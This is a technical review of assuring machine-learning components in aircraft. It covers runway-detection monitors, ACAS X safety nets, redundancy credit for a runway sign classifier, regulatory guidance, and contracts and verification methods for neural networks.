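If a network is wrong on 1 input in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those errors, an undetected error occurs on 1 input in 100,000. The monitor's miss rate has to be measured on inputs where the network fails. A monitor that uses the same camera as the network may work well on average and still miss most errors in glare, for the same reason that two networks fail together.

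Designers can also put several models inside one monitored function. Fenn and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the models form the untrusted function, while the trusted monitor and backup stay outside it. For example, three runway networks could vote, and the monitor could check the winning position against a satellite position and an airport map. The vote would mask a single network's error, and the monitor could still reject the parallel runway if all three networks chose it. Each model might also be simple enough to monitor separately. Fenn and colleagues are unsure whether this makes monitoring easier overall, because the separate monitors may be inconsistent or out of sync. Deciding between them may require another complex function, which would be as hard to assure as the first.

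### What the monitor has to achieve

Fenn and colleagues think runtime assurance has worked well in aviation, and cite an automatic system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. They have doubts about using it with ML. Apart from the assurance levels of the parts, they derive two conditions from current practice for the most critical functions. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the ML function in all operating conditions, and no failure of the ML function may cause the monitor to fail.

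They consider the second condition achievable in principle by isolating the monitor, but it is easy to violate by accident. Most networks need conventional software to crop and rescale each image first, and designers may be tempted to give the monitor the processed image too. If that software crops out the runway, the monitor receives the same faulty image as the network. The software must therefore meet the monitor's standard, or the monitor must process the raw image itself.

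The first condition is much harder, and Fenn and colleagues do not know whether anyone can meet it for ML. The difficulty depends on what the monitor observes:

- A monitor of the network's inputs has to recognise the images that will lead to a wrong output.
- A monitor of its outputs needs a definition of a safe output, which is hard to write without reference to the image.
- A monitor with its own sensors can check for conditions such as poor visibility, but only if designers already know which conditions cause errors.

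Fenn and colleagues also report that Jha, Rushby and Shankar object to giving the monitor separate sensors, because they expect the main perception system to be better equipped than any monitor. They would have the monitor use the same inputs as the main system, which would give it better data but also expose it to the same glare.

Many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned from data, so assuring them poses the same problem as assuring the components they monitor. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss errors on images that look ordinary.

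Two other designs avoid switching but have similar weaknesses. One replaces an uncertain estimate with a safe worst-case value, which works only if the network estimates its uncertainty correctly. The other enlarges the box around each detected object enough to contain the whole object, which doesn't help when the network misses an object. For missed objects, Fenn and colleagues suggest adding a second channel with different sensors and a different detector, and voting to resolve disagreements.

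### Monitors tested since 2023

Some later monitors can detect errors without being trained to recognize them. The 2025 landing system by Valentin and colleagues checks the four runway corners that its network marks in an image. A conventional program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the marked corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and measures the differences between the marked and calculated positions. It divides each difference by the network's reported uncertainty and rejects the image if the results are too large to be ordinary noise. Four corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation together have six unknowns, so two pieces of information remain for the check.

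In one real error, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft position fitted the marked corners, so the check could reject them. The team then applied an error of the same size to the other validation images and could clearly separate the altered cases from the normal ones. However, the check is weaker when the errors of different corners are correlated. If the corners shift together to match a real view of the runway from another position, the fit is perfect and the check detects nothing. For this reason, the check would probably accept a parallel runway of the same dimensions.

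*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested three other monitors on a small runway detector. The first checked whether the aircraft was inside the approach cone. The second compared brightness, saturation and two other image properties with their range in the training data. The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The first three columns below are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

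| Monitor | Errors passed | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Share of passed outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 15.6% | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 16.2% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors reduced the errors that got through from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but mainly by rejecting 41% of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced the errors to 12.0%. Of the outputs that passed all three monitors, 17.7% were still wrong.

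The test required a strict IoU of 0.7, and the monitors were deliberately simple. Some of the correct outputs that were rejected also came from outside the approach cone, where the network was not meant to work. Even so, the study concludes that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

Under the heaviest noise, the monitor that checked image properties rejected every image and therefore caught every error, while the monitor that checked internal values missed 94% of the errors. A designer can't assume that a monitor tested on clear images will work when the camera degrades.

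In 2026, Valentin and colleagues proposed checking whether a landing network's internal representation contains the information its prediction requires. They intend this check to complement detectors of unfamiliar images and of disagreement between networks, which suggests they don't expect any one monitor to be enough.

Road vehicles provide an example of a monitor with a mathematical guarantee. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design in which a conventional program detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

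*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. With hypothetical values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 metres, it would detect anything at least 0.7 metres high at a distance of 50 metres. Engineers can then calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and the earlier design could respond only with a full stop.

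The newer design avoids some unnecessary stops. When the monitor rejects a plan, it sends the violated limits back to the ML system and requests another plan. If the new plan also fails, the trusted backup takes over. The safety proof still holds because the monitor checks every plan before the car follows it. If there is time, a landing system could similarly request a corrected descent before ordering a go-around.

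These results partly answer Fenn and colleagues. Conventional monitors can catch particular kinds of error, sometimes with a guarantee, but none of this work demonstrates a monitor that catches every relevant failure of a camera-based landing function.

### A safety net for collision avoidance

Collision avoidance is the field where designers have come closest to catching every failure. ACAS X is a family of systems that issue advisories for avoiding another aircraft, such as to climb or turn left. Its developers calculated a score for each possible advisory in each situation and stored the scores in a table. The original table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a much reduced version for uncrewed aircraft exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space.

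A *safety net* corrects the networks' mistakes. Before flight, engineers run the network on every situation in the table and compare its advisory with the correct one. Where the two differ, they store the situation and the correct advisory in a smaller table. In flight, a program checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if the current situation is not listed.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built safety nets for two simplified, openly available systems based on early ACAS X prototypes.

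| | Horizontal advisories | Vertical advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the full table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share on which the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined systems reproduce the correct advisory in every listed situation. A less accurate network would need a larger safety net but would be just as safe in those situations. The systems take less than a ten-thousandth of a second to run on a desktop processor, and the function updates only about once a second.

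The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB needed for a reduced ACAS X table, but their systems cover far fewer situations; for example, the horizontal system fixes both aircraft's speeds. An array with one byte per situation could store all the advisories in about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the networks and safety nets take up. More compact storage would reduce the vertical system to an estimated 20 MiB. Christensen and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the size of a full system, which could have over a billion situations in each part of the table.

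The guarantee also applies only to the situations listed in the table. In flight, the system rounds the actual situation to the nearest one listed. At large height differences, the entries are 1,000 feet apart, so the system treats an aircraft 4,400 feet above as 4,000 feet above. An earlier hybrid system, from 2021, used formal verification, a form of mathematical proof, to cover whole ranges of values between the entries, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach.

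Fenn and colleagues concluded that the earlier system is effectively a single channel. The network handles some situations and the safety net handles the rest, so if either one fails, nothing covers its share. They see the main benefit as lower memory and power use, not safety, because a complete and correct table could do the whole job without a network. The same applies to the 2026 systems, whose safety nets correct known mistakes in what the networks learned but cannot replace a network that stops running.

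### Why a camera has no such table

A safety net requires a finite list of inputs and a correct answer for each. Collision avoidance has both because the networks copy an existing table, so engineers can find and resolve every disagreement between the network and the table before the first flight.

For a runway network, engineers have neither a list of every possible input nor an independent source of correct answers. The 2025 landing system by Valentin and colleagues works on image crops of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, the number of possible crops has more than 360,000 digits. Most would look like random noise, but nobody can list all those that show a runway. Engineers can label a sample of images on the ground, but those labels can't establish with certainty the correct answer for the next image in flight. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches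 for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* adds that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks, so there is no conventional program to supply the correct answers.

A landing aircraft has only partial references, such as the runway's known shape and a satellite position. A satellite position with an error of up to 20 metres could reveal a mix-up between parallel runways but could not guide the touchdown. If the models disagreed close to the ground, the aircraft would therefore still have to go around.

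## Assurance credit for redundancy and the runway sign classifier

Running several networks side by side can also reduce the evidence a developer must produce for each one. Under ARP4754B, the main industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, the parts of a redundant system may sometimes have a lower assurance level than the function they perform together. This would help with ML, because the stricter levels add objectives that nobody knows how to meet for a neural network.

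### How redundancy lowers an item's level

An *item* is a piece of software or hardware that developers build and check as one unit. An item that performs a function alone takes the function's full level. If the function fails only when two or more independent items go wrong, developers can choose between two reductions:

| Worst failure of the function | One item alone | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
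| Catastrophic | A | One item at A, the others at least C | Two items at B, the others at least C |
| Hazardous | B | One item at B, the others at least D | Two items at C, the others at least D |
| Major | C | One item at C | Two items at D |

Under either option, the remaining items must also meet whatever level their own failures would call for.

A level D process is more likely than a level C process to leave a mistake in an item. But with two items, that mistake produces a wrong output only if the other item goes wrong at the same time and in a matching way. Engineers judge this unlikely enough to make up for the lighter process if different people developed the items by different methods. No calculation can show that two level D items are equivalent to one at level C, because a level is not a probability.

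Developers can take the credit only once for each function. Without that limit, they could divide a level A item into two at level B, each of those into two at level C, and each of those into two at level D. Eight level D items would then support a function whose failure could kill everyone on board. Each division would rely on the claim that the new items share no mistakes, but any of the 28 pairs among the eight items might share one. ARP4754B therefore requires every further division to satisfy the original row of the table, so a catastrophic function must keep at least one item at level A or two at level B.

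The developer also has to show that the items are independent, and ARP4754B distinguishes two kinds of independence. Two functions are independent if they have different requirements, for example if one system finds the aircraft's position from a camera and another from satellites. A mistake in one set of requirements then doesn't affect the other system. Two items are independent in their development if they differ in design, for instance in their programming language, processor or team, even if both implement the same requirements.

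Two networks that look for the same object in the same image have at most the second kind of independence. Each network's assurance level can be lowered, but the requirements they share must still meet the function's full level. The comparator must also meet that level, because every output passes through it. The developer also looks for common causes of failure, such as a shared sensor or software tool.

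None of this requires measuring how often the items fail together. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that this omission is a weakness even for conventional software. It is a bigger weakness for ML, because a network that has passed every check at its level will still be wrong on some inputs, often the same inputs that other networks get wrong.

### Two level D networks for a level C function

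In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) applied the last row of the table to neural networks. Their system finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera at the front of the aircraft. They consider three uses for it. It would need level D as an aid that shows signs to the pilots. It would need level C as a safety monitor that warns the crew or brakes automatically, for example when the aircraft is about to pass a holding position sign without permission, and level B or A for fully autonomous taxiing.

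The team had already built the pilot aid with one network, YOLOv2. For the safety monitor, they added a second network, Faster R-CNN, and a conventional program that compares the two networks' outputs. If both networks report the same class of sign and their boxes overlap enough, the comparator passes on YOLOv2's output. Otherwise, it marks the output invalid. Each network is at level D, and the whole system is at level C.

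Eight requirements define the architecture:

| Requirement | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| RSC-A1: two dissimilar networks detect signs independently | YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN |
| RSC-A2: a safety monitor compares them and withholds outputs that differ too much | A comparator that checks sign class and box position |
| RSC-A3: the networks have dissimilar architectures | YOLOv2 finds and classifies signs in one stage and has a 19-layer backbone; Faster R-CNN first proposes regions, then classifies them, and has a 50-layer backbone |
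| RSC-A4: independent datasets for training and testing | Images from the FlightGear simulator for YOLOv2 and from X-Plane for Faster R-CNN |
| RSC-A5: different programming languages | MATLAB and Python |
| RSC-A6: dissimilar electronic hardware | None described; the team tested the models without installing them on aircraft hardware |
| RSC-A7: different individuals implement the networks | A different person developed each one |
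| RSC-A8: different individuals or groups verify them | Peer reviews, with no account of who reviewed which network |

The requirements on architecture and data (A3 and A4) matter most for errors that the networks have learned.

The datasets are less independent than the use of two simulators suggests, because both follow the same list of required conditions. The list covers three American airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day (dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk) and distances of 10 to 16 metres from the sign. It omits night, so neither network had to learn to recognise a sign in the dark. A4 also does not cover any earlier training of the backbones. Developers commonly download both types of backbone already trained on ImageNet, and Dmitriev and colleagues do not say whether they did so.

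The requirements do not include a second camera. The team excluded the camera and the software that prepares its images from the study because they can be certified with established methods. But a certified camera can still face into the sun, and the glare would affect both networks.

### The overlap threshold

The comparator needs a limit on how far two boxes around the same sign may differ. Dmitriev and colleagues ran both networks on the FlightGear test images and measured the IoU of each pair of boxes, which averaged 0.66. They set the threshold at 0.32 to keep availability above 95%.

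They also give a standard deviation of 0.54 for the IoU, which is impossible. A quantity that always lies between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, and with a mean of 0.66 the maximum is about 0.47. The team fitted a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters *a* = 5.88 and *b* = 3.01. The standard deviation of that curve is

√[*ab* / ((*a* + *b*)²(*a* + *b* + 1))] ≈ 0.15

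so the printed figure is probably a slip. It does not seem to have affected the threshold. On the fitted curve, about 1.8% of pairs fall below 0.32, and the threshold could rise to about 0.39 before it rejected 5%. The spare margin may be there for images on which the networks disagree about the class of sign, though the paper does not explain it.

A threshold of 0.32 is loose, since two boxes of equal size offset by half their width have an IoU of one third and still pass. This may be acceptable for reading signs, because the class also has to match and the exact position matters less. In a landing system, the same threshold would accept a sideways disagreement of half the runway's width.

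The choice of test images makes the availability figure hard to interpret. YOLOv2 was trained on images from FlightGear and Faster R-CNN was not, so some of the disagreement may come from the change of simulator. Real photographs would be unfamiliar to both networks. The networks might then disagree more often, which would reduce availability, or make the same errors, which the comparator would accept. The team also used the test images to choose the threshold, so those images are not an independent check on it.

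Availability per image also differs from availability per sign. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second covers the distance from 16 to 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, which allows about six images at ten per second. If the comparator rejected 5% of images at random, almost every sign would get at least one valid reading. But successive images of one sign are nearly the same, so the rejections may cluster, and in the worst case one sign in 20 would get no valid reading.

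### Objectives that rely on the architecture

DO-178C sets more objectives for software at each stricter level. Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D, some of them from a supplement on model-based development. They left out areas such as planning and source code, where ML changes little. By their count, they met 14 of the objectives directly and covered another four, which concern testing executable code, by testing the models instead. They used the architecture to justify the other five.

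Their detailed list supports only four of those five. For the fifth, an analysis of how software components exchange data and control each other, it states that traditional methods would work and that the case study did not include them. The four that do rely on the architecture are:

| Objective | Why a network does not meet it |
|---|---|
| Identify requirements that the design has added and report them to the safety assessment | Nobody can list everything a network has learned |
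| Trace low-level requirements to high-level ones | Individual parameters do not correspond to requirements |
| Show that tests cover the low-level requirements | No suitable measure of coverage exists |
| Show that tests execute every statement in the code | The measure is easy to satisfy and reveals almost nothing |

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains the last row: every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

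These objectives help developers find unintended behaviour. A comparator can detect some of it in operation, but only when the other network behaves differently. Suppose both networks have learned to recognise a holding position sign by its red background and make little use of the lettering. Both might then misclassify a badly faded sign in the same way. Traceability, if it were possible, would expose such a shortcut whether or not the networks shared it. The architecture is therefore a partial substitute for traceability, and its value depends on how rarely the two networks make the same error.

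### Weaknesses in the case

Dmitriev and colleagues report no rate of coincident failures. They take the spread in the IoU values as evidence that the networks are dissimilar, but IoU measures how closely two boxes match around a sign that both networks found. Two networks could draw quite different boxes and still misread the same signs. Faster R-CNN's average precision of 100% on its test images doesn't show that the networks fail independently either, since two networks cannot fail together on images where one of them makes no errors. Harder images would reveal more about whether their failures coincide.

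As a rough calculation, suppose an aircraft passes 20 signs per flight hour and any wrong reading shared by both networks is a major failure. To stay within the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the networks could share a wrong reading on at most one sign in 2 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6 million test signs without a shared error. The true requirement may be less strict, because many misreadings would be harmless, but a few thousand simulator images would still be far too few to show that the networks meet it.

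A comparator cannot mask an error, so the system gives no output when only one network is right. This is tolerable with pilots on board, because they are also watching for signs. An autonomous aircraft could stop on the taxiway, but it would need a third network or another source of information to keep moving.

Withholding the output has a further drawback in a warning system. If one network detects a holding position sign and the other misses it, the comparator suppresses the detection. With hypothetical miss rates of 2% each and independent misses, the pair would fail to report about 4% of signs, twice as many as one network alone. In most of these cases the invalid flag would at least indicate a problem, and a designer could use it to alert the crew. If both networks miss the sign, neither produces a box, so the comparator finds no disagreement and the result is the same as for a taxiway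 with no sign.

The team planned to work next on the autonomous version and on combining dissimilar networks with runtime assurance. One member, Johann Schumann, later contributed to the NASA memorandum *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024). Its advice on architecture covers monitors and trusted backup functions but does not recommend pairing dissimilar networks. It also leaves open how developers should determine and adjust the criticality of an ML component, and the classifier's move from level C to level D is such an adjustment.

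### What regulators accept

The classifier is a research case study, and regulators have been more cautious. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, EASA will at first accept only ML components that contain no level A or B items under its 2024 guidance. It also will not lower the level merely because an ML component is one part of a larger system.

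On a strict reading, both of the classifier's networks would have to meet level C, and the second network would earn no credit. An applicant might argue that being backed up by a dissimilar item is different from being part of a system. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not discuss that argument, and they expect EASA to revisit its limits as assurance methods improve. According to Dmitriev and colleagues, EASA's guidance has no equivalent of the four objectives that the classifier's architecture was meant to cover. Under that guidance, the second network might therefore be useful for safety without making up for any unmet objective.

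The FAA has dealt with ML through individual projects. In one, Collins Aerospace used a small network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA gave the network no relief from its requirements for being only one component of the software. This is weak evidence about redundancy, because the function was already at the lowest level with any safety effect and the project did not depend on a second network.

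The FAA has also told industry which properties of a trained model it expects applicants to specify and demonstrate, including the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data. These properties all describe a single model, and none covers how often two models fail on the same input, which is what an applicant most needs to demonstrate for a redundant design.

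EASA has since published NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal opened for three months of comments in November 2025, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A second proposal was due to follow in 2026.

The other is a new issue of the agency's technical guidance, which EASA (2026) opened for comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent, and so covers aircraft that would need to land without a pilot. EASA did not mention redundancy in its announcement or say whether the ban on reduced levels remains.

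An industry standard would probably do more to settle the question. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly developing one, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), with regulators taking part. According to slides on its seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition would cover only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not change afterwards. Developers could not use it for any ML item above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

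The draft also defines an *ML constituent* as one or more models, together with the data processing they need, that developers treat as a single entity for assurance. If each of two voting networks is its own constituent, a developer could try to show that they are independent under ARP4754B, but if the networks and their preprocessing form one constituent, there is no obvious basis for giving each network a lower level. The slides do not specify which arrangement would apply to a redundant pair.

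The committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that month, still lists ED-324 among the standards under development. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives June 2027 as the target for a supporting document.

Together with the table of reductions, these limits make it very hard to use voting alone for the most critical functions. Three networks behind a catastrophic function would need at least levels B, B and C, or A, C and C, but neither EASA's 2024 guidance nor the draft standard allows an ML item at A or B. One remaining possibility is to combine a conventional item at level A, such as a trusted monitor, with networks at level C. For a hazardous function, two dissimilar networks at level C would stay within the draft standard's limit. Both arrangements depend on regulators allowing the reduction for ML.

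### Three networks on the runway

In the FAA-sponsored study *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. They assume that the system, whose failure could be catastrophic, needs level A. They work for General Electric companies, and their conclusions are not FAA policy.

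The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own channel, in which a filter rejects unusual images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A flight management computer receives all three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

Paul and colleagues arrived at this design while building a safety argument from three *Overarching Properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual standards. *Intent* means the requirements correctly describe what people want the system to do. *Correctness* means the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means anything in the system that the requirements don't call for does no unacceptable harm.

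Innocuity is difficult to show for a network because nobody can identify which parts of it go beyond the requirements. Paul and colleagues instead ask developers to identify every way the ML component could contribute to a hazard and add a requirement to address each one. Some hazards cannot be handled inside the component. A network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary image and have no other information it could use to detect the error. Equipment that receives the output has to catch the error, which is why the design has three channels.

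Their requirement for that equipment is narrow. The flight management computer must announce a failure when all three channels disagree for ten cycles in a row. It need not announce one if two channels agree on a wrong position and the third is right. The requirement does not specify how far apart two estimates must be to disagree, and one cycle of agreement would restart the count. Assuming ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second would travel 60 metres before the announcement, and with a heading error of 2 degrees it would drift about 2 metres sideways.

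Announcing the failure may not be enough either. Paul and colleagues classify both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic. In the version with no human supervisor, the aircraft would still be moving fast with no valid guidance after the announcement, so the design would need a backup or a way to keep using one of the channels. This problem is harder than the sign classifier's, because the classifier can stop giving output and leave the task to the pilots.

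The channels may also have a lot in common. The study examines one small network, which other researchers trained on 179,327 simulated images of a single runway, and doesn't describe a different network for either of the other two channels. All the images came from a camera on the right wing, so networks for the nose and left wing would need their own data. The network's mean squared error was four to six times as high on night images as on morning, afternoon or overcast images. If all three channels used this network, they would all become less accurate at night, and their different camera positions would do little to prevent it.

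Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a "simple notional example" and say that other solutions exist. They do not use it to claim a lower assurance level for any channel, and their hazard assessment keeps the perception function at level A. This avoids the classifier's problem with reduced levels but leaves a larger one, because there is no agreed method for developing a network to level A. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report from the previous month, considers runtime assurance among other methods and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

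Paul and colleagues also list quantifying an ML model's failure probability, the way engineers do for a conventional sensor, as an open question. For their design, engineers would also need the probability that two of the three channels agree on a wrong position, which the study does not measure.

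## Contracts that state what one ML component will do

A developer can try to establish when a network is reliable, and how reliable it is, instead of using other networks to outvote its errors. A contract records the result so that other engineers can use it. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) defines a contract as a pair (*A*, *G*), where the assumption *A* describes the inputs that the component may receive and the guarantee *G* describes how it must then behave.

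A component satisfies its contract if the assumptions *A* imply the guarantee *G*, so the component may do anything when *A* is false. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, uses this rule to define the probability of satisfying a contract. This probability can be misleading because every case outside the assumptions counts as a success. For example, if a runway detector's assumptions hold on half of all approaches and it fails on 1% of those, it satisfies its contract on 99.5% of all approaches. A safety engineer also needs the failure rate within the assumptions and the share of approaches that fall outside them.

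### How contracts combine

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* describes a landing system with three stages. Their contracts might look like this, with hypothetical numbers:

| Stage | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A network draws a box around the runway | Light, weather and distance are within stated limits | The box contains the whole runway |
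| A second step finds the corners inside the box | The box contains the whole runway | Every corner is within one pixel of its true place |
| A conventional program calculates the position | Every corner is within one pixel of its true place | The position error is below 3% of the distance |

Two contracts compose if the first component's guarantee satisfies the second's assumption, as Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. Here each stage's guarantee is the next stage's assumption, so the position is accurate whenever the light, weather and distance are within their limits.

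Guarantees about networks are usually probabilistic, and the failure probabilities of successive stages can be added to bound that of the whole chain. If each of three stages violates its guarantee on at most 1 approach in 10,000 when its assumption holds, the chain fails on at most 3 in 10,000. Unlike the multiplication used for voting, this sum doesn't require the stages to fail independently.

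A contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A detector that works at ranges up to 3 nautical miles with errors of up to one pixel can replace one specified for 2 nautical miles and two pixels, and the proof for the rest of the system still holds. A retrained detector that is more accurate but works only in daylight can't replace it, because its contract adds an assumption. When engineers divide a design into parts, the parts' contracts, taken together, must refine the contract of the whole.

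### Guarantees that contradict each other

Gacek and colleagues prove the safety property of the whole system layer by layer, starting with the smallest components. Such a proof is worthless if nobody can build the components. For example, if two guarantees contradict each other, no components can satisfy both, but any conclusion follows from them, including that the aircraft is safe.

An automated check took about a second to find a contradiction in the requirements for a quad-redundant flight control system, which has four flight control computers. In each computer, one component sets the gain, a multiplier for the commands that go to the actuators. Engineers had written 17 requirements for this component in English. One called for a gain of 1 if the data link between the computers had failed. Another called for a gain of 0 if that link reported the component itself as failed. If a failed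 link sends such a report, the gain has to be both 1 and 0. The engineers who drafted the requirements missed this, and so did those who translated them into logic.

The check tests whether a contract is *realizable*, meaning that the component can respond to every input the assumptions allow with an output that satisfies all the guarantees, and can keep doing so indefinitely. An older check tested only whether all the guarantees could hold together in at least one situation. The two gain requirements would pass the older check because they conflict only when the link has failed and also reports a failure.

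Gacek and colleagues attribute the contradiction to a missing assumption, that a failed link never reports the component as failed. Adding this assumption repairs the logic, but the designers still have to make it true on the aircraft. Failed links that send false reports are a familiar fault, so the designers might need a circuit that stops a failed link from transmitting.

The team had also asked six groups of graduate students to specify a microwave oven's control software. All six proved the required safety properties, but only one group wrote component requirements that anyone could implement. Gacek and colleagues warn that engineers trying to complete a proof can change a component's requirements until nobody can build it.

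A requirement can pass the check even if no neural network can always meet it. For example, a requirement to mark every runway corner within one pixel contains no contradiction, because a correct answer always exists, but no network can meet it in thick fog.

### A contract for a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* gives numerical limits for the aircraft's position and attitude in vision-based landing, which a contract could use as assumptions. The rows on light and weather are hypothetical additions.

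| Assumption | Limits | Possible check in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Satellite position and airport map |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° below the horizontal | Satellite position and airport map |
| Sideways path angle | Up to 4° either side | Satellite position and airport map |
| Attitude | Roll and yaw up to 10° either way, pitch from −8° to 0° | Motion sensors |
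| Light | Daylight, with no sun glare on the runway | Clock, heading, image brightness |
| Weather | Whole runway visible, no snow on the markings | Airport weather report |

The guarantee might be that on at least 9,999 of 10,000 approaches, every box marked valid contains the whole runway and is at most 20% wider and taller than it. Without the limit on size, a box around the entire image would satisfy the contract.

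A satellite position is accurate enough to check whether the aircraft is within 3 nautical miles, even with an error of 20 metres. But this check fails when satellite navigation does, which is when vision-based landing is most valuable. Using the distance calculated from the camera image instead would be circular, because a detector that has misplaced the runway also gives the wrong distance.

The aircraft can calculate where the sun is, but not whether a wet runway will reflect sunlight into the lens. A weather report describes the airport at the time of the observation, so it may miss fog that has since drifted between the aircraft and the runway. Runtime monitors can reject some unsuitable images, though the simple monitors tested on runway detection also rejected many good images.

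Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that performance can be guaranteed only if the inputs fit the distribution identified during development. This assumption can't be checked on a single flight, because the distribution includes how often conditions such as low sun occur over many flights, which affects the overall failure rate.

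Developers can at least check their data on the ground. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents datasets for runway detection, describes how Cappi and colleagues turned limits on the whole system into requirements for individual images.

### What kinds of evidence can support the guarantee

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The property holds for every input in a defined region | Inputs outside that region |
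| Statistical estimation | An estimated failure probability over the operational design domain | Conditions missing from the model of the domain |
| Generalisation bound | How far the true error rate may be from the measured one | Where the errors occur |
| Conformal prediction | A region that contains the true answer at a chosen average rate | The rate in any one condition |
| Perception contract | The controller stays safe if errors remain within given limits | Whether the network's errors do remain within them |

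#### Proofs over a region of inputs

A formal verifier treats the network as a mathematical function *f* and proves something about all inputs in a region. A typical property for a classifier and an image *x* is

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most ε

A proof covers every input in a region, usually a small neighbourhood around one image, whereas tests can only sample that region. The proof doesn't show that the network's answer for that image is right, and it doesn't cover an image of the same runway taken in the evening.

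Durand and colleagues report that verifiers have been used successfully on collision-avoidance networks but are slow and don't scale to the vision models used in aerospace. Most verifiers deal with noise in individual pixels, which can represent sensor errors but not a change in brightness or scale.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with a more relevant kind of change, the distortion of a flat surface in an image when the viewpoint changes. Its runway classifier shows the method's current limits. The researchers shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels to suit current verifiers. The runway detectors in the conformal study take images of 640 by 640, which have 400 times as many pixels. The classifier only decides whether a runway is present, and its data left out every image in which the runway covered between 1 and 25 pixels, which may well be the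 hardest cases. The researchers also chose images for verification that the network already classified correctly.

#### The Xwing and Stanford landing study

Durand and colleagues, from the aviation company Xwing and Stanford University, estimate a failure probability over the whole operational design domain instead. They define

*P*(fail) = sum over all conditions *x* of *p*(*x*) × *F*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of meeting condition *x*, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the detector fails there and 0 if it doesn't. Random sampling would need a huge number of tests to find rare failures. Their method, *Bayesian safety validation*, tests the detector at a few points, fits an inexpensive statistical model that predicts where else it will fail, and uses that model to choose the next points. The final estimate weights the predicted failures by how likely each condition is.

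The detector marks the four corners of a runway. Its developers trained it on 23,442 real images from 45 flights and 5,000 synthetic ones, and a separate team was to keep 3,488 real images from nine other flights for certification. Images from the same landing sequence could not appear in both the training and certification sets. The training data were meant to cover every runway where the aircraft would operate, including those at the 65 airports that Xwing's cargo airline served. Limiting a contract to specific runways is sensible because an aircraft can easily check whether its destination is on a list.

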